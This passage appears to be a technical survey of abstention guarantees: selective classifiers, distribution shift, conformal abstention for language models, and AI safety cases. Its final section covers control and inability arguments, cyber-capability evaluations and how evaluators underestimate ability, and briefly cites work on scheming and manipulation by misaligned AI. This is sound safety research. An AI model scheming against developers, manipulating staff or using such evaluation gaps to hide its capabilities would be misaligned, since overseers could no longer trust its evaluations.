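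The published counts do not support the claimed 99.9% confidence. With about 25,000 calibration images, a coverage of 59.38% and an error rate of 1.81%, there were roughly 269 errors among 14,845 answers. The binomial formula then gives an upper limit of about 2.2% at 99.9% confidence, or 2.3% once δ is divided among 15 steps. The counts support a limit of 2.0% with only about 95% confidence. The true rate may well be below 2%, since the error rate on a separate test set was 1.89%.

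A smaller problem is that the proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the labels to choose it. Dividing δ among all the thresholds the search could have reached would fix this and raise the limit to about 2.5%.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fixes the thresholds before using any calibration labels. He trained one network on CIFAR-10 to 93% accuracy and divided δ = 0.05 among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. One of the scores was entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With a 5% target error rate, 1,000 calibration images and the entropy threshold, the network answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv had reported 96% coverage for the same target with a network of similar accuracy, but they used 5,000 calibration images and looser bounds, so the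 two coverage figures are not directly comparable.

The observed error rate of 2.05% is below the 5% target because the calibration sample is small, so the classifier abstains on many images that it could have answered without exceeding the target. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on two of Gogulapati's five scores could be certified to meet the 5% target. Both scores used the distance between an image's internal features and the typical features of its predicted class. Certifying 5% requires at least 171 answered images if none are errors and about 220 if one is an error. If two are errors, even 250 are not enough.

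Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. An unlucky user may therefore get a threshold that exceeds the target, and nothing limits how often this happens to a chosen δ. The dips in the risk–coverage curve are the main difficulty, because removing a single example can make the chosen threshold jump from one part of the curve to another. Angelopoulos proves that the selective risk is at most

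α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration examples and K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one example is left out. If K averages 5, then with α = 5% and 1,000 examples the extra term is just under one percentage point. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds another way to express doubt, in that a classifier which does answer may give a set of labels, and the method tries to keep the sets small.

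### Errors concentrated in one group

A 5% limit on selective risk applies to the average error rate over all the answers. If 4% of the answers concern one group of patients, every one of those could be wrong and the limit could still be met.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how abstention affects such groups. They used five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right label. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients. Jones and colleagues trained ordinary networks, grouped the cases by label and clue, and measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

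As the network abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group fell on CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the other three datasets, the worst group's results were mixed, and any gains were mostly small.

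Raising the threshold removes the least confident answers, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose that confidence, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. In a group with a mean of 1, 84% of answers are right, and abstaining whenever the absolute value of confidence is below 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. In a group with a mean of −0.5, only 31% are right, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. For a broad family of symmetric curves, Jones and colleagues prove that abstention raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below 50%.

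The remedy tested was to train the network to do well on its worst group instead of on average. This made accuracy much more even across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst group too. Such training requires group labels for the training data. Setting a separate threshold for each group would also require enough calibration examples from every group, and the system would have to identify the group of each new case, which is impossible in the X-ray example because the groups depend on the diagnosis.

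### When the inputs change

The confidence bounds also assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain, after training it on eight handwritten lower-case letters. On new examples of the same letters, it abstained on 21% of cases and got 0.02% of its answers wrong. When half of the test set were capitals, it still performed well, abstaining on 46% of cases with an error rate of 0.81%.

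Then they imitated a spammer. For each letter they took one image that another classifier had misread and made 3,000 copies of it, each with an imperceptible change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet abstained on only 24%, and the reported error rate was 76.78%. (Ordinary letters made up half of this test set too, which would keep the overall error rate below 50%, so the 76.78% presumably describes the copies alone.)

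An operator can watch for such changes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes an upper bound on the selective risk over a window of recent cases, and the bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. But the calculation uses the losses on those cases, so someone must first find out the right answers, and by then the errors may already have caused harm.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the learner examine the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h on the labelled examples. It then looks for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this search until no such rule disagrees with h on answered inputs that make up more than a fraction ε of the test set. The true rule is one of the candidates,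 so the answered inputs on which h can be wrong make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. Because all these rules agree with h on the training examples, the algorithm rarely abstains on inputs like those it was trained on.

In the threshold example, El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner always abstains in the gap around θ. Rejectron abstains there only when many test inputs fall in the gap, as they would if a spammer kept exploiting one misclassification.

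Suppose there are n labelled examples and n test inputs, and the class of rules has VC dimension d. (This is a measure of flexibility, equal to 1 for thresholds and to k + 1 for linear rules with k features.) With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever test inputs an adversary substitutes, wrong answers make up at most a fraction ε of the test set, and so do abstentions on inputs that the adversary left alone, where

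ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For a linear rule with nine features and n = 100,000, ε is about 6%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of d/n, which is slower than the d/n rate of ordinary learning, where test inputs resemble the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm for arbitrary test inputs can avoid this slower rate in the worst case.

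Another weakness of the guarantee is that it bounds errors as a share of all test inputs, including those on which the algorithm abstains. If Rejectron answered only 10% of the inputs, errors on 6% of all inputs would mean 60% of its answers were wrong. Coverage can be that low or lower, since an adversary may supply only unfamiliar inputs.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same between training and testing. If even the best rule in the class may err on 1% of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and needless abstentions are both below 3.5%. Rejectron also has to wait for a batch of inputs, so it suits a daily review of uploaded images better than an immediate decision. Later work makes some of the computation easier. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) requires only a weaker learning routine, while *Towards optimally abstaining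 from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives a method that chooses abstentions to minimise the worst-case loss and is efficient for linear regression.

For the handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler version. They trained a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and abstained on whatever clearly looked like a test input. At a suitable threshold, this gave few errors on both the spammer's copies and the capitals, and few abstentions on ordinary letters. When the inputs are people, such a system abstains mostly on those the training data left out. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases, for instance to classify gender from photographs. They recommend collecting more diverse training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

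## Conformal abstention in language models

Unlike a selective classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a language model can word one right answer in many ways and can invent wrong answers about anything. Users would therefore like it to reply "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Conformal methods calibrate when it gives that reply. They work with any model and any confidence score, but they need calibration questions with known answers, and the new question must be exchangeable with those questions. This means that every order of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them all and set one aside as the new question.

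The original method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It scores each of n calibration examples by how badly the true label fits the model's prediction, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new case, the set contains every label that scores no higher than this. The new case's true label is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, so the set contains it with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. (Conformal researchers call this probability "coverage", which has nothing to do with how often a system answers.)

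Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so researchers use the same conformal reasoning to decide when a language model should abstain or which claims to delete from its output.

### Calibrating "I don't know"

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's confidence by how well its answers to the same question agree. Google's Gemini Pro answered each question once in its most predictable setting and ten more times with some randomness. It then estimated how many of the ten meant the same as the first. The system gave the first answer if this number reached a threshold λ and otherwise abstained.

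To set λ, the developer runs the system on n calibration questions and counts, for each possible threshold, the number k of questions that it would answer wrongly. An abstention counts as no error. The rule picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

To see why this works, suppose we knew whether each of the n + 1 answers was right, including the answer to the new question. We could then find the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most a share α of the questions wrongly. This threshold doesn't depend on which question is new, and each is equally likely to be, so the system answers the new one wrongly with probability at most α. Since we don't yet know whether the new answer is right, the rule assumes it is wrong, hence the extra 1. This assumption can raise the threshold but never lower it, so it can't add wrong answers.

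With 100 calibration questions and a 5% target, the rule allows four wrong answers. With n ≤ 18 calibration questions, 1/(n + 1) is above 5%, so the system has to abstain on every new question. It did so in the experiments with 10 and 15 calibration questions, and abstained on 36% of new questions with 20. At a 10% target, the abstention rate went up and down because the number of allowed errors increases in steps. With 15 calibration questions, the rule allowed no errors and the system abstained on 50% of new questions. With 20, it allowed one error and abstention fell to 12%. With 25, it still allowed only one, and abstention rose to 31%.

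Larger calibration sets remove this jitter. On Temporal Sequences, a dataset of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, Gemini Pro got about 12% of questions wrong when it answered nearly all of them. With a 5% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 33% of questions and answered 3.5% wrongly. It withheld roughly three right answers for every wrong one it withheld. When the score was the model's own probability for its answer, the system abstained on 61%, because long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are right.

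With a target of wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions, the method abstained on 65% of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A simpler version of the score, which counts matching answers in whole numbers, abstained on every question once it had 300 calibration examples. The strictest setting at which this version still answers requires all ten extra answers to match the first, and even then it evidently answered more than 10% of all questions wrongly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that checking for agreement cannot detect when a model is confident in a false answer.

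The guarantee also depends on how wrong answers are identified. For Temporal Sequences, the model itself compared each answer with the official one. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of these comparisons by hand, they found four mistakes at the setting they chose. By the same formula, the true error rate may be up to 5/101, or about five percentage points, above the measured one. A 5% target therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is at most about 10%.

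Like Angelopoulos's guarantee for selective risk, the 5% limit holds only on average over calibration sets. A confidence bound would limit to δ the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a risk above the target, but it reduces coverage. With the most cautious bound in the study, the model abstained on every question with up to 300 calibration examples at both targets, and on 64% with 3,200 at the 5% target. The published results for the two tighter bounds can't be right for small samples. Ten trials without a failure give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so with ten calibration questions and a 10% target, the model must abstain on every question for the bound to be valid. With one of the two bounds, it answered almost every question and got 12.3% of questions wrong.

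### Deleting claims instead of refusing

A long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones, so refusing to give it discards the true ones too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes only the doubtful parts. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into separate claims, and scores each claim by how often it recurs in five alternative answers. The system removes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter text. For example, if a sentence says that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and served as the 16th president, the system should remove only the claim about his birthplace.

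The calibration is ordinary conformal prediction. For each annotated answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold such that no false claim remains at that threshold or any stricter one. With 49 annotated answers and α = 20%, the system uses the 40th-lowest of these thresholds. A new answer's threshold, ranked with the other 49, is equally likely to take any of the 50 positions, so with probability at least 80% every claim left in the new answer is true.

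This standard is demanding, since one false date makes a whole biography count as incorrect, and only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies met it. Raising the share to about 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. Most texts lost about that much, so the method was not simply deleting everything from the hard ones. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to about 93%. For mathematics problems, removing about a tenth gave a similar gain from 75%. Each dataset had only 50 answers, which Mohri and Hashimoto checked by hand. When they repeatedly split the 50 into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct texts had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

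An empty text contains no false claims, so it meets the guarantee too. A text that isn't empty can still lose most of its information. GPT-4's account of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore covered his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian, but the shortened version has little beyond his dates, his origins and the word "activist". In another example, GPT-4 listed several people called John Estes, and only the blues singer remained. Every claim about him may be true, but a reader looking for the politician would not learn that there is one.

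Deleting claims is riskier in chains of reasoning. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) sets out formally, the method tests the truth of each claim independently. A step in a proof can therefore pass the test and still be useless to the reader if the step before it has been deleted.

### Two limits that look alike

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, as Rejectron's guarantee does. I will call this share the overall risk. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model answers. A model that never answers has an overall risk of zero, so it satisfies any limit on overall risk. Its selective risk is undefined because it has answered no questions.

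Selective risk is overall risk divided by coverage, so the two can differ a lot at low coverage. In the TriviaQA experiment with 65% abstention, the system answered 7.1% of all questions wrongly, which is below the 10% target. But it answered only 35% of the questions, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. Someone who reads "at most 10% errors" and then receives an answer would probably expect it to be wrong much less often than that. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They argue that the useful probability is the one conditional on the system having answered, because the user can see whether it has.

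Overall risk is popular partly because it is easier to control. The proof above relies on the fact that overall risk never increases as the threshold rises, whereas selective risk can go up or down, as the risk–coverage curve showed.

### The least abstention each limit requires

Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the system answered everything, and suppose that it exceeds the target α. If each loss is at most 1, abstaining on a share a of questions lowers the overall risk by at most a. Meeting the target therefore requires μ − a ≤ α, or

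a ≥ μ − α.

For selective risk, the answered questions make up a share 1 − a and may contribute a loss of at most α(1 − a). The withheld ones account for at most a. So μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, which rearranges to

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 questions wrong and the target is 10%. Withholding 140 wrong answers leaves 100, which is 10% of all the questions but 11.6% of the 860 answered. The system has to withhold 156 wrong answers to bring the selective risk down to 10%, leaving 84 wrong among the 844 answered.

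Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves the formula for selective risk and uses it to check whether a target is feasible before anyone calibrates anything. These are the floors for a 10% target, with base risks averaged over five models:

| Dataset | Base risk μ | Least abstention, overall risk | Least abstention, selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL (names in news) | 0.356 | 25.6% | 28.4% |
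| Few-NERD (names in Wikipedia) | 0.540 | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| WNUT (names in social media) | 0.480 | 38.0% | 42.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.441 | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| NQ Open (Google queries) | 0.804 | 70.4% | 78.2% |
| MMLU, science | 0.516 | 41.6% | 46.2% |
| MMLU, humanities | 0.333 | 23.3% | 25.9% |
| JSON extraction | 0.033 | 0% | 0% |

The largest model in the study, with 72 billion parameters, had a base risk of 24% on CoNLL, so its floor for selective risk was 15.6%.

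The floors on abstention hold for any score and any amount of calibration data, so even someone who knew exactly which answers were wrong couldn't abstain less often. If a single answer can never lose more than some M below 1, the floor for selective risk rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because each abstention then removes less loss. This did not change the floors in Kotte's data, because every dataset except JSON extraction contained complete failures, and the floor for JSON extraction was already zero.

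A developer can lower the floor only by improving the answers or grading them differently. Across three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, average base risk fell from 49% with 3 billion parameters to 36% with 14 billion. All the models in the study are weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would presumably have lower floors on the same questions. Some of the errors may also be correct answers in different words, because an answer to a trivia question counted as right only if it matched the official wording exactly.

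### 716 attempts at a certificate

Kotte then tested how often a certificate is possible in practice, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (four sizes of Qwen2.5, one Gemma 3 and one Ministral). The eight datasets cover four tasks: finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and extracting data into JSON. Combining these models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and four targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%) gave 716 configurations.

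Each configuration used 60% of the data for calibration and the rest for testing. The procedure started at the strictest threshold and lowered it as long as a 90% confidence bound on the selective risk stayed within the target. If the bound exceeded the target even at the strictest threshold, there was no certificate, and the system had to abstain on every input.

Kotte compared three bounds. Hoeffding's adds to the observed risk a margin that depends only on the number of answers. Bernstein's also uses the variance of the losses. The third comes from a betting test, in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the risk is below the target. The test certifies a threshold if the gambler reaches ten units. If the risk is at or above the target, no betting strategy can expect a profit, so the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%.

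Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations (7.1%), Bernstein's 72 (10.1%) and the betting test 80 (11.2%). No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, the betting test produced one violation in 409 certificates. Its 10% error rate would have allowed about 40.

Nearly all the certificates came from the easiest task. These are the counts for the betting test, which certified the most:

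| Task | Configurations per target | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 81 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Factual questions | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple choice | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| JSON extraction | 22 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

Outside JSON extraction, 8 of 628 configurations got a certificate, and none did at a target of 5% or 10%. With Hoeffding's bound, 47 of the 51 certificates were for JSON extraction. The models already made few mistakes on that task, perhaps because the documents follow templates, as Kotte notes. So the method mostly certified systems that needed little or no abstention, and none of those that users have most reason to distrust.

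Looser targets helped somewhat. At a target error rate of 30%, the best bound certified 16% of the name-finding configurations, 8% of the factual-question configurations and 11% of the multiple-choice configurations. At 40%, the figures were 28%, 13% and 19%. A 40% error rate might be tolerable for sorting documents that a person will read anyway, but it is hard to call it a safety guarantee.

### Why real systems abstain more than the floor

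A system can reach the 37.9% floor for TriviaQA only if it withholds nothing but wrong answers, and confidence scores are not nearly good enough for that. One measure of a score is the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 50% for a coin toss. The best general score in the study was self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the main one. It reached 82% on TriviaQA, 71% on CoNLL and only 60% on the science questions. Some of the other scores were close to 50%.

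How often a model must abstain depends on how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones. As a rough calculation, suppose that the scores of right and wrong TriviaQA answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a right answer outranks a wrong one 82% of the time. With a base risk of 0.441, a selective risk of 10% then requires abstaining on about 78% of questions, even if the developer knows both curves exactly. That is about twice the abstention rate that a perfect score would require. If a score carries no information, the selective risk equals the base risk at every threshold, and the model can meet the target only by abstaining on every question. No configuration that had failed with each score alone succeeded when several scores were combined.

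Partial errors force the system to abstain more often. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the base risk is 0.5, and for a target of 0.25 the floor on the abstention rate is one third. Meeting the target at that rate would require every withheld answer to have a loss of 1, but the worst third of answers have an average loss of only 0.83. Even with perfect ranking, the system has to withhold half of its answers.

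At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's margin in Kotte's version is √(ln 20/(2n)), where n is the number of answered calibration questions. This margin falls to 10% only at n = 150, so a 10% target requires at least 150 answered questions, even if every answer is correct. The humanities dataset has 240 calibration questions, of which the models get about 160 right, so the score would have to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly to meet that target.

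JSON extraction had 360 calibration examples, which gives Hoeffding's bound a margin of 6.4%. Because this margin exceeds the 5% target, the bound could not have certified even a model that made no errors. It certified none of the 22 configurations, whereas the betting test certified 12. Sample size matters less with better bounds. When Kotte reduced the calibration share to 10% of the data, Hoeffding's bound certified 1.1% of configurations and the betting test certified 4.2%.

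A tighter standard bound, which Kotte describes only as an alternative, certified 94 of the 716. Its violation rate over the five splits was 1.25%, still far below the permitted 10%, so it looks like the better choice. But it certified only 13% of the total, and the remaining failures are mostly due to the models and their scores.

### When the questions change

All of this assumes that the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration set. Kotte tested what happens when this assumption fails by calibrating on one dataset and applying the threshold to another. The transfers were from names in news to names in social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia to Google queries. The selective risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and transfer. In the other two, the system answered almost nothing. The base risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so meeting the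 target required withholding at least a third of the answers in every case.

Online calibration tries to correct for such changes by adjusting the threshold after each result. A sensible rule raises the threshold after a wrong answer and lowers it slightly otherwise. Over a long run, this should keep the overall risk near the target α, but the selective risk is then about α divided by coverage, which can be far higher. Kotte reports that an online rule also failed on 14 of the 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. As printed, however, the rule lowers the threshold when errors are too frequent, which makes the system answer more. The results are consistent with this, since on half of the transfers the rule withheld at most 10% of answers, although at least 40% of the models' answers were wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well online calibration works when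 done properly.

Kotte's other remedy is a monitor that tracks a confidence bound for each threshold as results come in, and answers only at thresholds whose bound is within the target. It certified none of the 16 transfers and abstained on every question. Kotte correctly counts this as zero violations, but the same would be true of any system that never answers. The monitor did answer when the target was achievable. On JSON extraction with a 10% target, it returned 65% of one model's outputs, all of them correct, and on CoNLL with a 40% target, it returned 97%, with a risk of 26%.

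The monitor must receive the correct answer to every question, including those whose answers it withheld. That is plausible where a slower check runs on everything afterwards, but not in most other settings. Kotte argues that checking only the answered questions can never be enough, because an adversary could make the first answer wrong.

But the same adversary defeats the monitor. Suppose the model is right about everything while the monitor is still abstaining, and wrong about everything once the monitor starts to answer. The monitor's bound applies to the average risk of all questions above the threshold, including the correct answers it withheld. Those keep the average low, so the monitor would go on answering for a while with every answer wrong. Under arbitrary change, the monitor controls this running average, not the risk of the answers that users see.

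### Choosing the answer rate

All the methods so far fix a target risk and accept whatever coverage results, whereas Xu and colleagues let the user fix how often the system answers. The threshold is the corresponding quantile of the calibration questions' uncertainty scores. In their notation, α is the abstention rate, not the target risk. With n calibration questions, the system answers a new one with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This participation guarantee holds under exchangeability and rules out a system that never answers.

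Xu and colleagues add a lower bound on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose the model gets 500 of 1,000 calibration questions right. If it answers only 600 of them, including 450 of the 500 it gets right, then 75% of its answers are correct. The formula also makes small corrections for sample size. In their experiments on six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers given using their best score were correct.

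This second bound is weaker than it looks because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With ten calibration questions, all answered correctly, and a participation rate of 80%, the formula guarantees that about 92% of answers will be right. Yet a model that is right only 80% of the time has an 11% chance of answering all ten correctly. With thousands of questions, the gap between measured and true accuracy would be small. Even then, the method fixes how many questions the model answers regardless of its accuracy, so a weak model gives wrong answers where the earlier methods would have abstained.

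### What an average can hide

Every guarantee in this section is marginal, meaning it holds on average over the questions people ask. A conditional guarantee would hold for each kind of question separately. Under a marginal guarantee, errors can concentrate in one kind of question. If a tenth of all questions concern drug doses and the system answers 40% of those wrongly, they add only four percentage points to the overall risk, which may still meet a 5% target. If it does, more calibration data with the same mix of questions won't reveal a violation, because the marginal guarantee holds.

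Calibrating each kind of question separately has the same drawbacks as setting a separate threshold for each group. For a 5% limit on overall risk, the system needs at least 19 calibration questions of each kind before it can answer any new question of that kind, and the guarantee still holds only on average within each kind.

The distinction between questions that have an answer and questions that don't, such as those with a false premise, matters for almost any chatbot. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) reports that, across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but were about the same for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones that the model got wrong. A threshold on confidence can therefore meet an average target while the system still answers questions it should reject.

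Wagner instead uses two thresholds, one for answer confidence and one for answerability, which a small classifier estimates from the model's internal activations. The policy limits the rate of answering unanswerable questions to 15% and the rate of wrong answers to 50%, both with 90% confidence. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it met both limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it was the only policy in the comparison that could be certified. However, a 50% limit on wrong answers is very loose, and the models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

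The benchmark also makes answerability look easier to detect than it is. Its unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical, and a classifier given only which words a question contained ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 87% of the time. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Confidence now distinguished the two kinds of question little better than chance, and the classifier that uses the activations fell from at least 97% to about 70%. That classifier could still certify the 15% limit on four of the five models, but the system then accepted only 9% to 25% of the questions with sound premises.

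## An inability safety case: the cyber template

A safety case informs the decision to deploy a whole model, whereas conformal abstention decides whether to give a single answer. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit, such as 0.1%. The developer writes the case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, decides whether it holds up. Rejecting the case is an abstention, because the evaluator cannot rule out that the model is dangerous but has not shown that it is.

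Clymer and colleagues sort the possible safety arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestricted model might cause the harm but claims that measures such as monitoring prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. In a deference argument, AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch for the model. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as models improve, so when one kind no longer works, a developer can fall back on the next. For example, a developer who can no longer rule out an ability can add safeguards and make a control argument.

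They rate inability arguments as strong and practical but unlikely to last, because a system that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses inability in its sketch of an early safety case. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, apply the argument to models that might manipulate a developer's staff, and they too expect it to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. (Google DeepMind has made an inability case for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.)

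### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Their template is a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain these terms: a claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite its evidence. It runs as follows:

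1. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" without a number, because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical limits reliably.
2. The claim splits in two, one part for conventional attacks and one for novel attacks unlike any seen before.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI system helps a "technical non-expert" attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities.
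4. The developer works out what the attacker would need help with, here finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, and picks proxy tasks that test the same skills safely. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The threshold is the score that an apprentice would get.
5. Evaluators run the tasks in several ways. The model may work alone as an agent or with some human oversight, or volunteers may attempt the tasks with its help.
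6. If the model scores below the threshold, and reviewers find no errors and no lack of elicitation, the developer concludes that it cannot provide the help.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), someone in the non-expert tier might be a data analyst with little security knowledge, and someone in the apprentice tier has roughly one to three years' experience in the field.

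The last step rests on two conditional claims. If the model could help the attacker, it could do the proxy tasks, and if it could do the proxy tasks, it would have scored above the threshold. The model scored below it, so it cannot help the attacker. The logic is valid, but both conditionals are empirical claims that need support.

Novel attacks don't fit this scheme, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template relies instead on monitoring, a plan for revising the case and a procedure for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters: harm may spread faster than the monitors notice it, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model at all. This half of the case is about the developer's ability to react, even though the claim above it is that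 the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template attaches evidence directly to that claim without an argument to connect them.

### A safety margin, with invented numbers

Suppose a suite has 100 challenges, and experts consider a model dangerous if it can solve 60 of them at full ability. Evaluators rarely bring out a model's full ability, so suppose also that the measured score falls short of it by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of 10 challenges and a standard deviation of 8. The developer sets a threshold at 60 minus a safety margin and certifies the model only if its measured score is below that threshold. The table compares a dangerous model, which can solve exactly 60 challenges, with a safe one, which can solve 40.

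| Margin | Certify if the score is below | Dangerous model: chance of a false certificate | Safe model: chance of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 89% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 40 | 11% | 11% |
| 30 | 30 | 0.6% | 50% |

Without a margin, the dangerous model usually gets a certificate, because the evaluators typically see it solve only about 50 challenges. Widening the margin fixes this but denies the safe model a certificate increasingly often. Better elicitation reduces both errors. If the evaluators could eliminate the average shortfall and halve the spread, a margin of 10 would reduce each error rate to 0.6%.

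The table is accurate only if the assumed shortfall is. If the shortfall actually averages 20 challenges, a margin of 20 falsely certifies the dangerous model half the time. In practice both the shortfall and the figure of 60 are expert judgements, so the certificate's soundness is only argued.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in such an argument, using a seven-part fragment of the cyber template. If all seven parts must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At the same 99.3% per part, confidence in a 30-part case would be 81%. Few judgements about attackers or executives deserve 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence than a single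 chain.

They also asked 50 simulated experts, run on the small model GPT-4o-mini, how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. The panel's estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%. These estimates are illustrative at best, and they assume the developer has done nothing about the defeaters, but they give no reason to think 99.3% is easy to reach.

### How much ability do evaluators miss?

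An agent's score depends heavily on how long it may work, which evaluators usually limit in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14 hours is probably an extrapolation, since AISI's longest task in May 2026 took 12. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

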